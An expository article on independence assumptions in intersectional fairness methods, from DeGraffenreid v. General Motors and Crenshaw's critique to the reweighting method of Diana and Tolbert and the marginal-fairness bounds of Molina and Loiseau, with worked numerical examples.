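# Independence assumptions about group membership in fairness methods

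## Overlapping groups and three kinds of independence

In statistics and machine learning, a fairness method is a procedure for measuring or correcting how a decision rule treats different groups of people. The rule might be a program that ranks job applicants, a credit score, or a company's hiring policy. An analyst first picks one or more protected attributes, which are characteristics such as race or sex that should not expose anyone to unfair treatment. Everyone has a race, a sex, and an age, so the groups overlap. People who share a particular combination of memberships, such as Black women, form an intersection.

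Intersections of groups are numerous and often small, which makes bias against them hard to measure directly. Some methods instead assume that belonging to one group carries no information about belonging to another, and calculate the bias at an intersection from the bias in each group separately. "Independence" covers several different assumptions here, and a method may need only one of them.

### DeGraffenreid v. General Motors

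American courts faced this problem well before computer scientists did. In the 1970s five Black women sued General Motors and the United Automobile Workers over layoffs at GM's St. Louis assembly plant. The union contract required GM to lay off its most recent hires first, and the women argued that this rule perpetuated past discrimination. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit set out the largely undisputed facts in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). Before 1970 GM employed one Black woman, a janitor, and none of the women who made seats and upholstery in the plant's "cushion room" was Black. GM then hired 6 Black women for production work in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. By late 1973 it had 155 Black women among roughly 8,500 employees, under 2%, in a metropolitan area where they made up nearly 22% of the population. The layoffs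 of January 1974 included everyone hired after May 1968, and therefore every Black woman in production.

Judge Wangelin of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri had already dismissed the suit in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976). He held that the women could sue over race or over sex, "but not a combination of both". He dismissed the sex claim partly because GM had hired women before the Civil Rights Act of 1964 took effect, so the seniority system did not perpetuate a past exclusion of women. He thought the race claim was viable but belonged with another suit against GM. When the judge in that suit refused to merge the two, Wangelin dismissed the race claim as well but left the women free to file it again.

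GM passed the check on sex, but Wangelin never carried out the check on race, though people often retell the case as if GM had passed both. The appeals court upheld part of the result, reversed part, and said it did "not subscribe entirely" to his reasoning.

Still, the check on sex is enough to show the flaw that the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw described in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989). The women whose employment cleared GM were white. By counting them as evidence of how the company treated women in general, the court ignored the history of Black women at the plant. Crenshaw called this a single-axis framework. In her account, courts took white women's experience as the model of sex discrimination and Black men's experience as the model of race discrimination, and protected Black women only where their experience matched one or the other. She also pointed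 out that white men who complain of reverse discrimination are making a combined claim about race and sex too, yet she knew of no court that had rejected such a claim for that reason.

Other courts disagreed. In *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association*, the Fifth Circuit held that an employer can discriminate against Black women without discriminating against Black men or white women. *The Race Plus Sex Theory of Discrimination*, a legal article on the later cases, discusses this ruling and describes a loophole that works against Black men. An employer who wants to exclude them can hire a Black woman, which seems to rule out racial bias, and a white man, which seems to rule out sex bias.

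### Marginal and intersectional fairness

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, 200 of them Black and 500 of them women, and the employer accepts half.

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 180 of 400 (45%) | 220 of 400 (55%) | 400 of 800 (50%) |
| Black | 70 of 100 (70%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Both races | 250 of 500 (50%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |

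An employer accepts Black and white applicants at the same rate, and men and women at the same rate, but it accepts 30% of Black women and 70% of Black men. An auditor who checked race and sex separately would miss this gap.

This hiring policy has marginal fairness, meaning equal treatment across the values of each protected attribute taken alone. (The name comes from the margins of a table like this one, where the totals appear.) It lacks intersectional fairness, which is equal treatment across every combination of those values. "Equal treatment" here means equal acceptance rates, but both definitions also work for error rates or other measures.

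The averages hide the harm because higher rates for other groups offset it. Black women in the table fall 20 points below the overall rate of 50%. There are four times as many white women, so an advantage of 5 points for them brings the rate for all women back to 50%. When an intersection is smaller, a smaller advantage elsewhere offsets the same shortfall, so its members can be treated worse without changing the averages.

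If every intersection has the same acceptance rate, then any group made up of those intersections has that rate too. Yang, Cisse and Koyejo (2020) prove this for a broad class of fairness measures in *Fairness with Overlapping Groups*, and confirm that the converse fails. They call marginal fairness "independent group fairness" because the analyst considers each attribute independently, but the term doesn't imply that the attributes are statistically independent.

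### How many intersections there are

Intersectional fairness is the stronger guarantee, but checking every intersection is difficult, mostly because there are too many. A person either belongs or does not belong to each group, so each added group doubles the number of combinations, and k groups give 2^k intersections. An audit for marginal fairness has only 2k categories to compare, as Yang and colleagues note. With three groups, that is 6 categories against 8 intersections; with ten, it is 20 against 1,024; and with twenty, it is 40 against more than a million.

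Many intersections in a real dataset are empty, and many others contain so few people that an acceptance rate computed from them is mostly noise. Ten thousand people spread evenly over the 1,024 intersections of ten groups would leave fewer than ten in each, and real populations are much less evenly spread. If each of the ten groups held a tenth of humanity and memberships were unrelated, one person in ten billion would belong to all ten, so the expected number of such people alive today would be less than one.

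Judges have worried about both the number of combined groups and their small size. Judge Wangelin warned of new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopter*, another case Crenshaw examines, the problem was sample size. The court would not let a Black woman represent all the women at the company, so she could not use the large overall gap between men and women in supervisory jobs. She had to prove her case with figures on Black women alone, who held between 0 and 2.2% of first-level supervisory posts. Promoting two more Black women would have produced the expected number, and the court declined to infer discrimination from such a small shortfall.

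An assumption that let analysts skip the count would be worth a good deal, then. The literature contains three candidates.

### Membership independence

Membership independence is a claim about who is in the population. For two groups A and B, it is the claim that

Pr(A and B) = Pr(A) × Pr(B).

If race and sex are independent in a town that is 20% Black and 50% female, then 10% of the town is Black women. Race and sex are usually roughly independent, since knowing a person's sex is little help in guessing their race. Race and postal code are not independent where neighbourhoods are segregated. Diana and Tolbert (2024), in *Correcting Underrepresentation and Intersectional Bias for Classification*, give race and sex as an example of a reasonable use of the independence assumption, and race and postal code as an example of a bad one. They need the assumption for a model that estimates bias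 for each group rather than for each intersection of groups.

With more than two groups, the product rule has to hold for every subset of them, not just every pair. Suppose three groups each contain half the population, and every two of them share exactly a quarter of it. Every pair satisfies the product rule, but it is still possible that nobody belongs to all three groups, while the rule predicts that one person in eight does.

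Groups defined by two values of the same attribute are not even pairwise independent when each person can have only one value. If a form allows one answer about race, nobody is recorded as both Black and Asian, so the share of people in both groups is zero. Independence would require that share to equal the product of the two groups' shares, which is greater than zero.

### Conditional independence

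Conditional independence is the same claim about a subset, usually the people with some outcome Y:

Pr(A and B | Y) = Pr(A | Y) × Pr(B | Y).

The bar means "among those with". The outcome could be getting the job, repaying a loan or being arrested. In Diana and Tolbert, it is a positive label in the data, such as an income above $50,000.

GM's plant is an example of how this can fail. Race and sex were presumably close to unrelated in St. Louis as a whole, but selection had linked them tightly among the people GM had hired before 1970, and none of the women in the cushion room were Black. Selection can also remove a dependence. A college might pick a carefully balanced class that satisfies the product rule from a town where two memberships usually go together. Evidence for membership independence is therefore not evidence for conditional independence, and a method that relies on both has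 to defend each of them.

### Separable disadvantage

Both of those claims are about headcounts. Separable disadvantage is a claim about harm, namely that the disadvantage at an intersection follows from the single-group disadvantages by a fixed rule. Writing D for the size of a disadvantage, it is the claim that

D(A and B) = f(D(A), D(B))

for some f chosen in advance, most often adding or multiplying. Any departure from the rule is an interaction.

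Suppose a firm gets applications from 100 white men, 100 white women, 100 Black men and 100 Black women, and would accept 80 from each group if it treated everyone alike. One biased screener throws out half the applications from Black candidates, regardless of gender, and another throws out half the applications from women, regardless of race. The firm ends up accepting 80 white men, 40 white women, 40 Black men and 20 Black women. Being Black halves an applicant's chance of acceptance, and so does being a woman. A Black woman's chance is halved twice, so the combined effect is exactly the product of the two separate effects.

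The two disadvantages are not independent under an additive rule. Being Black lowers the acceptance rate by 40 percentage points, and so does being a woman, so adding the two effects predicts a rate of zero for Black women, whose actual rate is 20%. From the same numbers, an analyst who multiplies the effects could report no interaction, while one who adds them could report an interaction in Black women's favour. A claim about "interaction" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the rule.

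### None of the three implies equal treatment

The firm with two screeners satisfies all three claims. Each intersection is a quarter of the applicants, as membership independence requires. Of the 180 people accepted, a third are Black, a third are women and a ninth are Black women, as conditional independence requires. The harms also multiply exactly. But the firm accepts 80% of white men and 20% of Black women, so independence can make the treatment of an intersection predictable from the treatment of its groups without making it fair.

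The assumptions can extend a finding of marginal fairness to intersections of groups. Suppose Black people and women each have the same acceptance rate as applicants overall. Each group then makes up the same share of accepted applicants as of all applicants. If the product rule holds in both pools, Black women also make up the same share of both, so their acceptance rate equals the overall rate. Separable disadvantage gives the same result, because the penalties for being Black and for being a woman are both zero and so add up to zero.

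The table of 1,000 applicants must therefore break one of these conditions. The applicants as a whole obey the product rule, since 20% are Black, 50% are women and 10% are Black women. Among the 500 successful applicants, a fifth are Black and half are women, so the rule predicts 50 Black women, but there are only 30. An auditor who assumed conditional independence would have approved this employer after two easy checks. To test the assumption, the auditor would have had to count the Black women, which the assumption was meant to make unnecessary.

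### Additive and interactive intersectionality

The dispute over separable disadvantage has an older counterpart in the theory of intersectionality, Crenshaw's term for how forms of subordination such as racism and sexism combine. Diana and Tolbert borrow the philosopher Tommy Curry's distinction between two readings of intersectionality. On the additive reading, a person with several subordinate identities suffers the sum of the oppressions that go with each. On the interactive reading, the identities affect one another and people experience them as one, so a Black woman faces a kind of discrimination that neither Black men nor white women face. Proponents of both readings expected people with more subordinate identities to face more discrimination, but they differ on whether anyone could calculate how much more from the separate effect of each identity.

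Diana and Tolbert place their own model closer to the additive reading, but one of their opening examples is hard to reconcile with it. They cite research showing that Black men are unfairly imprisoned on drug charges at much higher rates than white men, and describe this as discrimination distinct from what Black women face. An additive model can explain this only by counting being male as a disadvantage in drug enforcement, though it was plainly an advantage in GM's hiring. The model can still hold in both settings, but the size of each disadvantage has to be set separately for each one.

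Crenshaw gives some support to each side. She compares discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where cars coming from one direction or from several at once can cause an injury. She writes that Black women sometimes have experiences much like those of white women and sometimes much like those of Black men. Often they face "double-discrimination", the combined effect of practices that discriminate by race and practices that discriminate by sex, which is close to what the two screeners do. And sometimes they are harmed specifically as Black women, which is "not the sum of race and sex discrimination". If she is right that all of these occur, separable disadvantage will hold for some practices and fail for others, and only evidence about the particular practice can settle which. Some later philosophers would reject even this, because they deny that race and sex are separate ingredients in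 a person's life.

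## Assuming independence so that intersectional bias can be estimated

Diana and Tolbert argue in detail for calculating the bias at an intersection from the bias in each group. They consider a dataset that is missing some of its positive examples, such as good job candidates whom a biased recruiter never put on file. The recruiter omitted candidates at a different, unknown rate for each group, and many candidates belong to several groups. Diana and Tolbert estimate one rate per group, combine the rates with a formula that depends on independence, and use each recorded candidate to represent the missing ones.

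### Learning from data with missing positives

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, had already studied this problem for two groups that do not overlap, an advantaged group A and a disadvantaged group B. In their basic model, the training data include every example from A and every negative example from B, but each positive example from B is kept only with probability β, the retention rate.

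A program trained on such data can learn to reject people whom the best possible rule would accept. Training usually means choosing the rule that makes the fewest errors on the data. Take 90 people in B whom the best possible rule would accept, and suppose 60 are positive and 30 are negative, because even the best rule makes some errors. If only a third of the positives remain in the data, there are 20 positives and 30 negatives, and the program makes fewer errors by rejecting everyone like them. Blum and Stangl use the same proportions in their illustration.

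They prove that a fairness constraint can prevent this. Equal opportunity requires a rule to accept the same share of each group's positives. Under that constraint, a rule that rejects all of B must also reject all of A, which causes many errors on A's undamaged data. If B is less than half the population and the best rule is wrong about fewer than a third of people, then, with enough data, the most accurate rule that satisfies the constraint on the biased data is the best rule for the original population. This holds for any retention rate above zero. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, prove that Blum and Stangl's general conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They also extend the result to other kinds of noise, data distributions and families of rules, though still with only two groups.

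Blum and Stangl also consider a more direct repair, which is to count each surviving positive from B as 1/β people. With a retention rate β of one-third, each survivor counts three times, and the 20 positives once again outweigh the 30 negatives. This requires knowing β, which Blum and Stangl infer by comparing B with A. To do so, they assume equal base rates, meaning that the same share of each group is truly positive. They accept that this assumption may be unrealistic in some settings, but argue that it fits others better, such as crimes that two groups commit at similar rates and are arrested for at very different rates.

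They also warn that this kind of correction depends on the exact form of the bias. In one of their examples, a quarter of group B is truly positive, but the collected data omits two-thirds of the group's negatives and labels half of its positives as negative. A quarter of the remaining examples still have a positive label, so reweighting changes nothing despite the wrong labels.

### Overlapping groups and an unbiased sample

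Diana and Tolbert drop both conditions that made β easy to infer. Their groups can overlap and can have different base rates. Without equal base rates, an analyst who has only biased data cannot tell how many positive examples are missing. If 25% of a group's recorded examples are positive, the true rate could be 25% with nothing missing, or 50% with two-thirds of the positives missing. In place of the two conditions, the method needs a small unbiased sample and an assumption of independence.

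An unbiased sample might come from a period when an institution stopped filtering applicants. Diana and Tolbert's example is open admissions at the City University of New York (CUNY), which allowed any graduate of the city's high schools to attend one of its colleges. According to an article by Stephen Steinberg for the staff union PSC-CUNY, the university's board had planned to phase in open admissions between 1971 and 1975, but the policy started in the autumn of 1970 after a student strike in 1969. First-time enrollment rose from 19,959 in 1969 to 38,256 in 1972. The first open class was 75% larger than the previous year's, according to the CUNY Digital History Archive's *1970-1977 Open Admissions*.

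Such rapid growth is also a reason for caution, because the unbiased sample has to come from the same population that the biased data was filtered from. Open admissions removed a filter, but it probably also encouraged people to apply who would not have done so before. The classes of 1969 and 1970 would then differ in who applied as well as in who was admitted, and a difference in base rates between them could come from the new applicants.

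### Why assume independence

The strongest argument for assuming independence is that it requires far fewer retention rates. When groups overlap, the chance that the filter keeps a person can depend on their whole combination of memberships, so ten groups could require 1,024 separate rates. Under independence, Diana and Tolbert need only eleven, one for each group and one for the whole population. They can even calculate a rate for an intersection that does not appear in the unbiased sample.

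Diana and Tolbert first tried a model, described in an appendix, in which only the bias parameters were independent. Each membership multiplies a person's chance of survival by a fixed factor, whatever their other memberships, and the groups can overlap in any pattern. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the factors resemble the coefficients of a linear regression with a person's memberships as inputs. But Diana and Tolbert could not work out what the output variable should be. The outputs would also all come from a single dataset, so they would not be independent of one another, and the noise would vary with group size. The usual error bounds for linear regression do not allow for either problem.

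They therefore assumed that memberships were independent too. This let them use simple proportions within each group and bound the error in those proportions with Chernoff inequalities, which limit how far a sample proportion is likely to be from the true one. They made the assumption for mathematical convenience, not because they had found it to be true of populations. The obstacles they describe mostly concern proving an error bound. Statisticians often fit regressions whose noise varies between observations, so the weaker assumption may still be usable in practice.

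They also give empirical arguments. Many pairs of race and sex categories in their datasets were only weakly correlated, and they report that the method performed well even on data that violated the assumption. The analyst also chooses the groups and can avoid pairs that are obviously related. In the first version of the paper, they added that a numerical model of intersectionality makes testable predictions, so evidence can count against it.

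### The three assumptions

Diana and Tolbert apply the product rule to three pools of people: everyone, all the positives, and the positives that survive the filter. For two groups A and B, with + for a positive example and R for an example that the filter retains, the assumptions are:

- Assumption 2.1: Pr(A and B) = Pr(A) × Pr(B)
- Assumption 2.2: Pr(A and B | +) = Pr(A | +) × Pr(B | +)
- Assumption 2.3: Pr(A and B | R, +) = Pr(A | R, +) × Pr(B | R, +)

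Assumption 2.1 is membership independence, and the other two are conditional independence before and after filtering. The model also requires the filter to keep every negative example.

An example with 1,000 positives satisfies both of the conditional assumptions:

| Positives who belong to | Before filtering | Retention rate | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither group | 400 | 1 | 400 |
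| The first group only | 400 | 0.8 | 320 |
| The second group only | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Both groups | 100 | 0.4 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 0.81 | 810 |

Before filtering, half of the positives are in the first group, a fifth are in the second and a tenth are in both, which satisfies the product rule. Of the 810 positives left after filtering, 360 are in the first group and 90 are in the second. The rule gives 360 × 90 / 810 = 40 people in both, which is correct.

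The filter preserves independence here because belonging to the first group multiplies a person's chance of passing it by 0.8, belonging to the second multiplies it by 0.5, and belonging to both multiplies it by 0.4, the product of the two. If memberships are independent among the positives before filtering, they stay independent afterwards only if the retention rates multiply in this way. Together, the two conditional assumptions about membership therefore imply that the disadvantages of belonging to each group multiply. A recruiter who was harsher towards people in both groups than this product implies would break the model, even if memberships were independent among the candidates.

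### Lemma 2.1 and impossible probabilities

The first result that Diana and Tolbert derive from these assumptions gives the base rate at an intersection. Bayes' rule states that

Pr(+ | A and B) = Pr(A and B | +) × Pr(+) / Pr(A and B).

Assumption 2.2 splits the first term into a product, and Assumption 2.1 does the same for the denominator. Applying Bayes' rule again to each group gives

Pr(+ | A and B) = p_A × p_B / p_0,

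where p_A and p_B are the base rates of the two groups and p_0 is the overall base rate.

This formula can produce a probability above 1. If 50% of the population and 80% of each group are positive, the formula gives a base rate of 0.8 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.28 for people in both groups. Suppose there are 1,000 people, 500 of them positive, and two groups of 200 with 160 positives each. If memberships are independent in the population, 40 people belong to both groups. If memberships are also independent among the 500 positives, then 160 × 160 / 500, or about 51, positives belong to both groups. That is more than the 40 people in both groups, so the two assumptions cannot both be true here.

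An analyst can therefore sometimes refute the assumptions using only the rates for single groups. The formula fails this way only when at least one of the two groups has a base rate above the overall rate. That could easily happen if a "positive" is an arrest and the police target the groups.

Passing the test is weak evidence. For the earlier table of 1,000 job applicants, Lemma 2.1 predicts an acceptance rate of 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 50% for Black women, which is possible, but the actual rate was 30%.

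### Lemma 2.2: the retention rate of a group

Lemma 2.2 shows how to find the retention rate of a single group, and it does not require independence. The filter leaves the negatives alone, so a group's odds, meaning its positives per negative, fall by exactly the retention rate. If p_A is the true share of positives in the group and p_βA is the share in the biased data, then

β_A = [p_βA / (1 − p_βA)] ÷ [p_A / (1 − p_A)].

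Suppose the example also has 1,000 negatives, spread over the groups in the same way as the positives. The first group then has 500 positives and 500 negatives. Filtering leaves it with 360 positives and all 500 negatives, so the odds fall from 1 to 0.72, and its retention rate is 0.72. The second group starts with 200 positives and 200 negatives and ends with 90 positives and 200 negatives, so its retention rate is 0.45.

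These rates are lower than the 0.8 and 0.5 in the table because they cover everyone in each group. The first group's 500 positives include 100 people who are also in the second group, and only 40 of those survive.

The lemma would give the wrong answer in Blum and Stangl's example, where negatives are lost and labels are wrong. The share of positive labels is a quarter both before and after these errors, so even with a perfect unbiased sample, an analyst would calculate a retention rate of 1 and correct nothing. Diana and Tolbert acknowledge that they consider only under-representation, though they think their model could be extended to other biases.

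### Lemma 2.3: the retention rate at an intersection

To find how many positives in both groups survive, Diana and Tolbert start with Bayes' rule again, this time only among the positives:

Pr(R | A and B, +) = Pr(A and B | R, +) × Pr(R | +) / Pr(A and B | +).

Assumption 2.3 turns the first term into a product, and Assumption 2.2 turns the denominator into one. After rearranging, the right-hand side is

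Pr(R | +) × [Pr(A | R, +) / Pr(A | +)] × [Pr(B | R, +) / Pr(B | +)].

The first factor is the overall retention rate, β_0. By Bayes' rule, the first bracket equals β_A / β_0, since a group's share of the positives grows or shrinks according to how well its members survive compared with everyone else. The second bracket is β_B / β_0 for the same reason. The result is

Pr(R | A and B, +) = β_A × β_B / β_0.

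For n groups, the formula multiplies the n retention rates and divides by β_0 a total of n − 1 times.

In the example, this gives 0.72 × 0.45 / 0.81 = 0.4, the correct rate for people in both groups. Without the division, the result would be 0.324, which is too low because it applies the average loss twice. Positives in the first group survive at 8/9 of the overall rate and positives in the second at 5/9 of it, so positives in both groups survive at 0.81 × 8/9 × 5/9 = 0.4.

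The derivation does not use Assumption 2.1. The calculation still holds when two memberships are strongly related in the population, as long as they are independent among the positives both before and after filtering. Checking for independence in the whole population therefore doesn't show whether the correction will work. Assumption 2.1 matters for the base rates in Lemma 2.1, but the correction does not use those rates.

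### From retention rates to a trained model

Diana and Tolbert use the retention rates to weight each example. A negative example has a weight of 1. A positive example has a weight of one divided by its retention rate, so a positive in both groups has a weight of 1 / 0.4 = 2.5. For a positive that belongs to n groups, the weight is β_0^(n − 1) divided by the product of those groups' retention rates.

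Their Algorithm 1 has four steps:

1. Use the unbiased sample to estimate the share of positives in each group and in the population.
2. Estimate the same shares in the biased data.
3. Calculate a retention rate for each group from its two shares, using the odds formula in Lemma 2.2, and an overall retention rate for the population.
4. Train on the biased data, choosing the rule with the lowest weighted error.

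An analyst needs the unbiased sample only to estimate a few proportions, so most of the training data can be biased. They can also reuse the estimated retention rates on new data from the same filter. This is a big advantage when unbiased data are expensive and a complicated model needs many examples.

Theorem 3.1 gives sample sizes large enough for this to work, based on the user's choice of a margin of error ε, below 1/9, and a probability of failure δ. If both samples are at least that large, then with probability 1 − δ the trained rule's weighted error on the biased data is within ε of its true error in the original population. In Theorem 3.2, Diana and Tolbert conclude that the algorithm's rule is close to the best in the family of rules it searches.

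The theorem can require large unbiased samples, though its formula is ambiguous about which group's retention rate it uses. With the retention rates from the example, a base rate of 0.5 in each group, a margin of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, it requires about 60,000 unbiased examples from each group on the more favourable reading and about 600,000 on the other. Worst-case bounds are often much larger than what a method needs in practice, so the method may work with fewer examples, but these figures do not support the claim that a small unbiased sample is enough.

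Under independence, the model needs only one more retention rate for each new group, rather than a separate estimate for every intersection. But the unbiased sample needed for the guarantee still grows quickly with the number of groups. The largest possible weight can grow exponentially, because someone in many badly filtered groups has to represent a great many missing people. If the overall retention rate is 0.8 and the lowest group rate is 0.4, then on the less favourable reading, going from two groups to ten multiplies the unbiased sample required from each group by more than 100,000.

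Another weakness of the bound for the biased sample is that it probably understates how much biased data a complicated model needs. The bound depends on the logarithm of the VC dimension, a measure of how complicated the available rules can be, while standard bounds of this kind use either the logarithm of the number of rules or the VC dimension itself.

The theorem also applies only to overall error, as Diana and Tolbert point out. If an intersection contains 1% of the population, its error rate could be 50 percentage points too high and add only half a point to the overall error. The guarantee can therefore hold even if the method works very poorly for the people it is meant to help, although better data may well help them in practice.

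### People who belong to no other group

Two details of the method do not match its definitions, and Diana and Tolbert discuss neither. The figures here come from a new calculation with the 1,000 positives.

The first problem is with the weights. Lemma 2.3 gives the retention rate for everyone who belongs to at least the named groups, but Diana and Tolbert apply it to people who belong to exactly those groups. For the first group, this rate is 0.72, which includes people who are also in the second group. They note that the formula gives β_A for someone in only one group, "as desired", but the correct rate for people in the first group only is 0.8. For people in neither group, the formula gives the overall rate of 0.81, although all of them are retained.

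| Positives who belong to | True number | Survivors | Correct weight | Weight from the formula | Number after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither group | 400 | 400 | 1 | 1.23 | 494 |
| The first group only | 400 | 320 | 1.25 | 1.39 | 444 |
| The second group only | 100 | 50 | 2 | 2.22 | 111 |
| Both groups | 100 | 40 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 810 | | | 1,149 |

The weights produce 149 too many positives. They give the right number of positives who belong to both groups, but these people make up 8.7% of the weighted positives, compared with 10% in the original population. This is still clearly better than their 4.9% share in the biased data. Collecting more data would not remove the error, because the formula gives these weights even when every retention rate in it is correct. Theorem 3.1 assumes the weights are correct, so its guarantee does not cover this error.

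The repair requires no new assumptions. If memberships are independent, non-memberships are too, so the analyst can also use the retention rates of people outside each group. Of the 500 positives outside the first group, 450 survive, and of the 800 outside the second, 720 survive, so both rates are 0.9. The estimated retention rate is then 0.9 × 0.9 / 0.81 = 1 for people in neither group, 0.72 × 0.9 / 0.81 = 0.8 for people in the first group only, and 0.9 × 0.45 / 0.81 = 0.5 for people in the second only. All three estimates are correct. The analyst needs one more rate for each group, but can compute it from the same two samples without counting anyone at an intersection.

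### The overall retention rate

The second detail is that step 3 of the algorithm estimates a different quantity from the β_0 that Diana and Tolbert define. Their β_0 is the fraction of positives that survive the filter, but step 3 divides positives' share of the biased data by their share of the unbiased data. The two differ because removing positives also makes the dataset smaller. With 1,000 negatives in the example, positives fall from 50% of the data to 810 / 1,810, or 44.8%. The estimate is therefore about 0.90, but the true retention rate is 0.81.

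This may be a slip of notation. The ratio would be correct if the first share were the number of surviving positives divided by the size of the dataset before filtering. But Diana and Tolbert define it as a share of the biased data, and in the appendix they use the same ratio when they bound the estimate's error.

With 0.895 in place of 0.81, the formula gives a retention rate of 0.36 for people in both groups, and their weight rises from 2.5 to 2.76. The error is smaller when positives are rarer. With 19,000 negatives instead of 1,000, the ratio would be about 0.818, which is within 1% of the true rate. The odds formula from Lemma 2.2, applied to the whole population, gives exactly 0.81 in both cases.

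The two errors can partly offset each other. When the example has 1,000 negatives and the analyst corrects neither error, people in both groups make up 9.9% of the weighted positives, which is almost exactly right, but only by coincidence. With 19,000 negatives, the ratio is nearly correct and no longer offsets the error in the weights, so their share falls back to about 8.8%.

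## Measuring the dependence and correcting for it

Diana and Tolbert need independence to be at least roughly true, because their weights are wrong where it fails. An analyst can also use independence as a baseline, by calculating what an intersection would look like if memberships were independent, measuring how far the data depart from that, and using the departure to limit the error. Molina and Loiseau (2022) develop this approach in detail in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, where they study how much they can learn about the intersections from auditing each protected attribute alone.

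### What independence predicts

Even perfect independence between attributes does not protect people at intersections. In an example from Yang and colleagues, half the population has each of three attributes, half the population is positive, and 60% of the positives have each attribute. The positive rate is therefore 60% among people with a given attribute and 40% among people without it. Because the attributes are independent both in the population and among the positives, each attribute a person has multiplies the overall positive rate of 0.5 by 1.2, and each one they lack multiplies it by 0.8.

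| Attributes a person has | Share of population | Positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1/8 | 0.864 |
| Two | 3/8 | 0.576 |
| One | 3/8 | 0.384 |
| None | 1/8 | 0.256 |

An audit of any single attribute would find a gap of 20 percentage points, but the gap between the extreme intersections is 61 points. Yang and colleagues say that the effects "pile on". Independence lets an analyst calculate the larger gap from the smaller ones but does not reduce it.

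These rates describe the true labels, and a program trained on those labels can behave quite differently. Yang and colleagues work out the most accurate predictions under two fairness constraints, defining error as the average distance between an intersection's acceptance rate and its positive rate. The lowest possible error is 0.148 under intersectional fairness and 0.1 under marginal fairness, but the rule that achieves 0.1 accepts 46.4% of people with all three attributes and 65.6% of people with none, which reverses the order of their positive rates. An audit of any single attribute would find acceptance rates of exactly 50% for people with and without it. The attributes are still independent in the population but not among the people the rule accepts, so an auditor has to examine the predictions themselves, as Molina and Loiseau do.

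### Unfairness as a log ratio

Molina and Loiseau take a classifier as given and compare how often it assigns an outcome y, such as acceptance, to two intersections a and a′:

u(y, a, a′) = | log [ Pr(y | a) / Pr(y | a′) ] |

The intersectional unfairness, u*, is the largest value of this quantity over all outcomes and all pairs of intersections. The marginal unfairness of an attribute is calculated the same way, using only that attribute's values. Zero means equal treatment, and 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, means that one group gets some outcome twice as often as another.

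They prefer ratios to differences because, with many attributes, the largest difference between two acceptance rates is usually close to 1 for any model not designed to be fair, which makes models hard to compare. But the ratio is the same for rates of 1% and 2% as for rates of 40% and 80%, and u* is infinite if the classifier accepts nobody in even one intersection.

u* depends on the worst-treated intersection, however small, so it is hard to estimate. It is undefined if any intersection is empty in the sample. Analysts can add a small constant to every count so that each rate exists, but when data are scarce, the estimate depends mostly on the constant.

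Marginal unfairness is much easier to estimate, but Molina and Loiseau give an example in which it is useless. Two independent attributes divide a population into four equal intersections. The classifier accepts three-quarters of the people who have exactly one attribute and a quarter of those who have both or neither. For each attribute, the acceptance rate is one-half both for people who have it and for people who don't, so both marginal unfairnesses are zero, while u* is log 3, or about 1.10. The 1,000 job applicants in the earlier table follow the same pattern, with a u* of log(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85.

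### Proposition 3.1

By Molina and Loiseau's Proposition 3.1, u* can be calculated from marginal unfairness alone if the attributes are independent both in the population and among the people who receive each prediction. The marginal unfairnesses are summed separately for each outcome, and u* is the largest of these sums.

As in Diana and Tolbert's Lemma 2.1, independence splits Bayes' rule into products, which gives

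Pr(y | a) = Pr(y) × [Pr(y | a₁) / Pr(y)] × … × [Pr(y | a_d) / Pr(y)],

where a₁ to a_d are the person's values on the d attributes. Each attribute contributes its own factor, so the highest rate belongs to people with the most favoured value of every attribute, and the lowest to people with the least favoured value of every attribute. The ratio between these rates is the product of the single-attribute ratios, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. This is separable disadvantage with multiplication as the rule.

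The formula gives the right answer for the positive labels in Yang and colleagues' example. Each attribute has a ratio of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.375, which equals 0.864 / 0.256. For the negative labels, each attribute's ratio is also 1.5, so the formula again predicts 3.375. But 74.4% of people with none of the attributes are negative, compared with 13.6% of people with all three, a ratio of about 5.5. The conditions of Proposition 3.1 must therefore fail here. The attributes are independent among the positives but not among the negatives. Only 3.4% of the negatives have all three attributes, while the product rule predicts 6.4%.

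### Why the exact condition almost never holds

Molina and Loiseau concede that their conditions "are almost never randomly satisfied". For a yes-or-no prediction, the law of total covariance shows exactly why.

The covariance of two memberships A and B is Pr(A and B) − Pr(A) × Pr(B), the amount by which the product rule fails. If a classifier accepts a share p of the population, then

cov(A, B) = p × cov(A, B | accepted) + (1 − p) × cov(A, B | rejected) + p × (1 − p) × g_A × g_B,

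where g_A is group A's share of the accepted people minus its share of the rejected people, and g_B is the same for group B. Independence in the population makes the left side zero. Independence given each prediction makes the first two terms on the right zero. The last term must then be zero as well, so either g_A or g_B is zero, and the classifier accepts members of that group at the same rate as everyone else. The argument applies to every pair of attributes, and to every pair of values if an attribute has more than two. At most one attribute can be related to the prediction.

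Proposition 3.1 is therefore of little use when the prediction is binary. If its conditions hold exactly, the sum has at most one nonzero term, and u* is the marginal unfairness of one attribute. The conditions fail if two attributes matter, as they do at the firm with two biased screeners described earlier. The product rule holds exactly among the firm's 180 successful applicants, but not among the 220 it rejected. The rejected applicants include 140 Black people and 140 women, so the rule predicts about 89 Black women among them, but there are 80.

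Statisticians know this result in a more general form. Sadeghi (2017), in *Faithfulness of Probability Distributions and Graphs*, calls the property singleton-transitivity and credits Judea Pearl with showing in 1988 that binary and Gaussian distributions always have it. *Dependence and Relevance* (2016) contains a version for sets of binary variables, provided that every combination of values has a positive probability.

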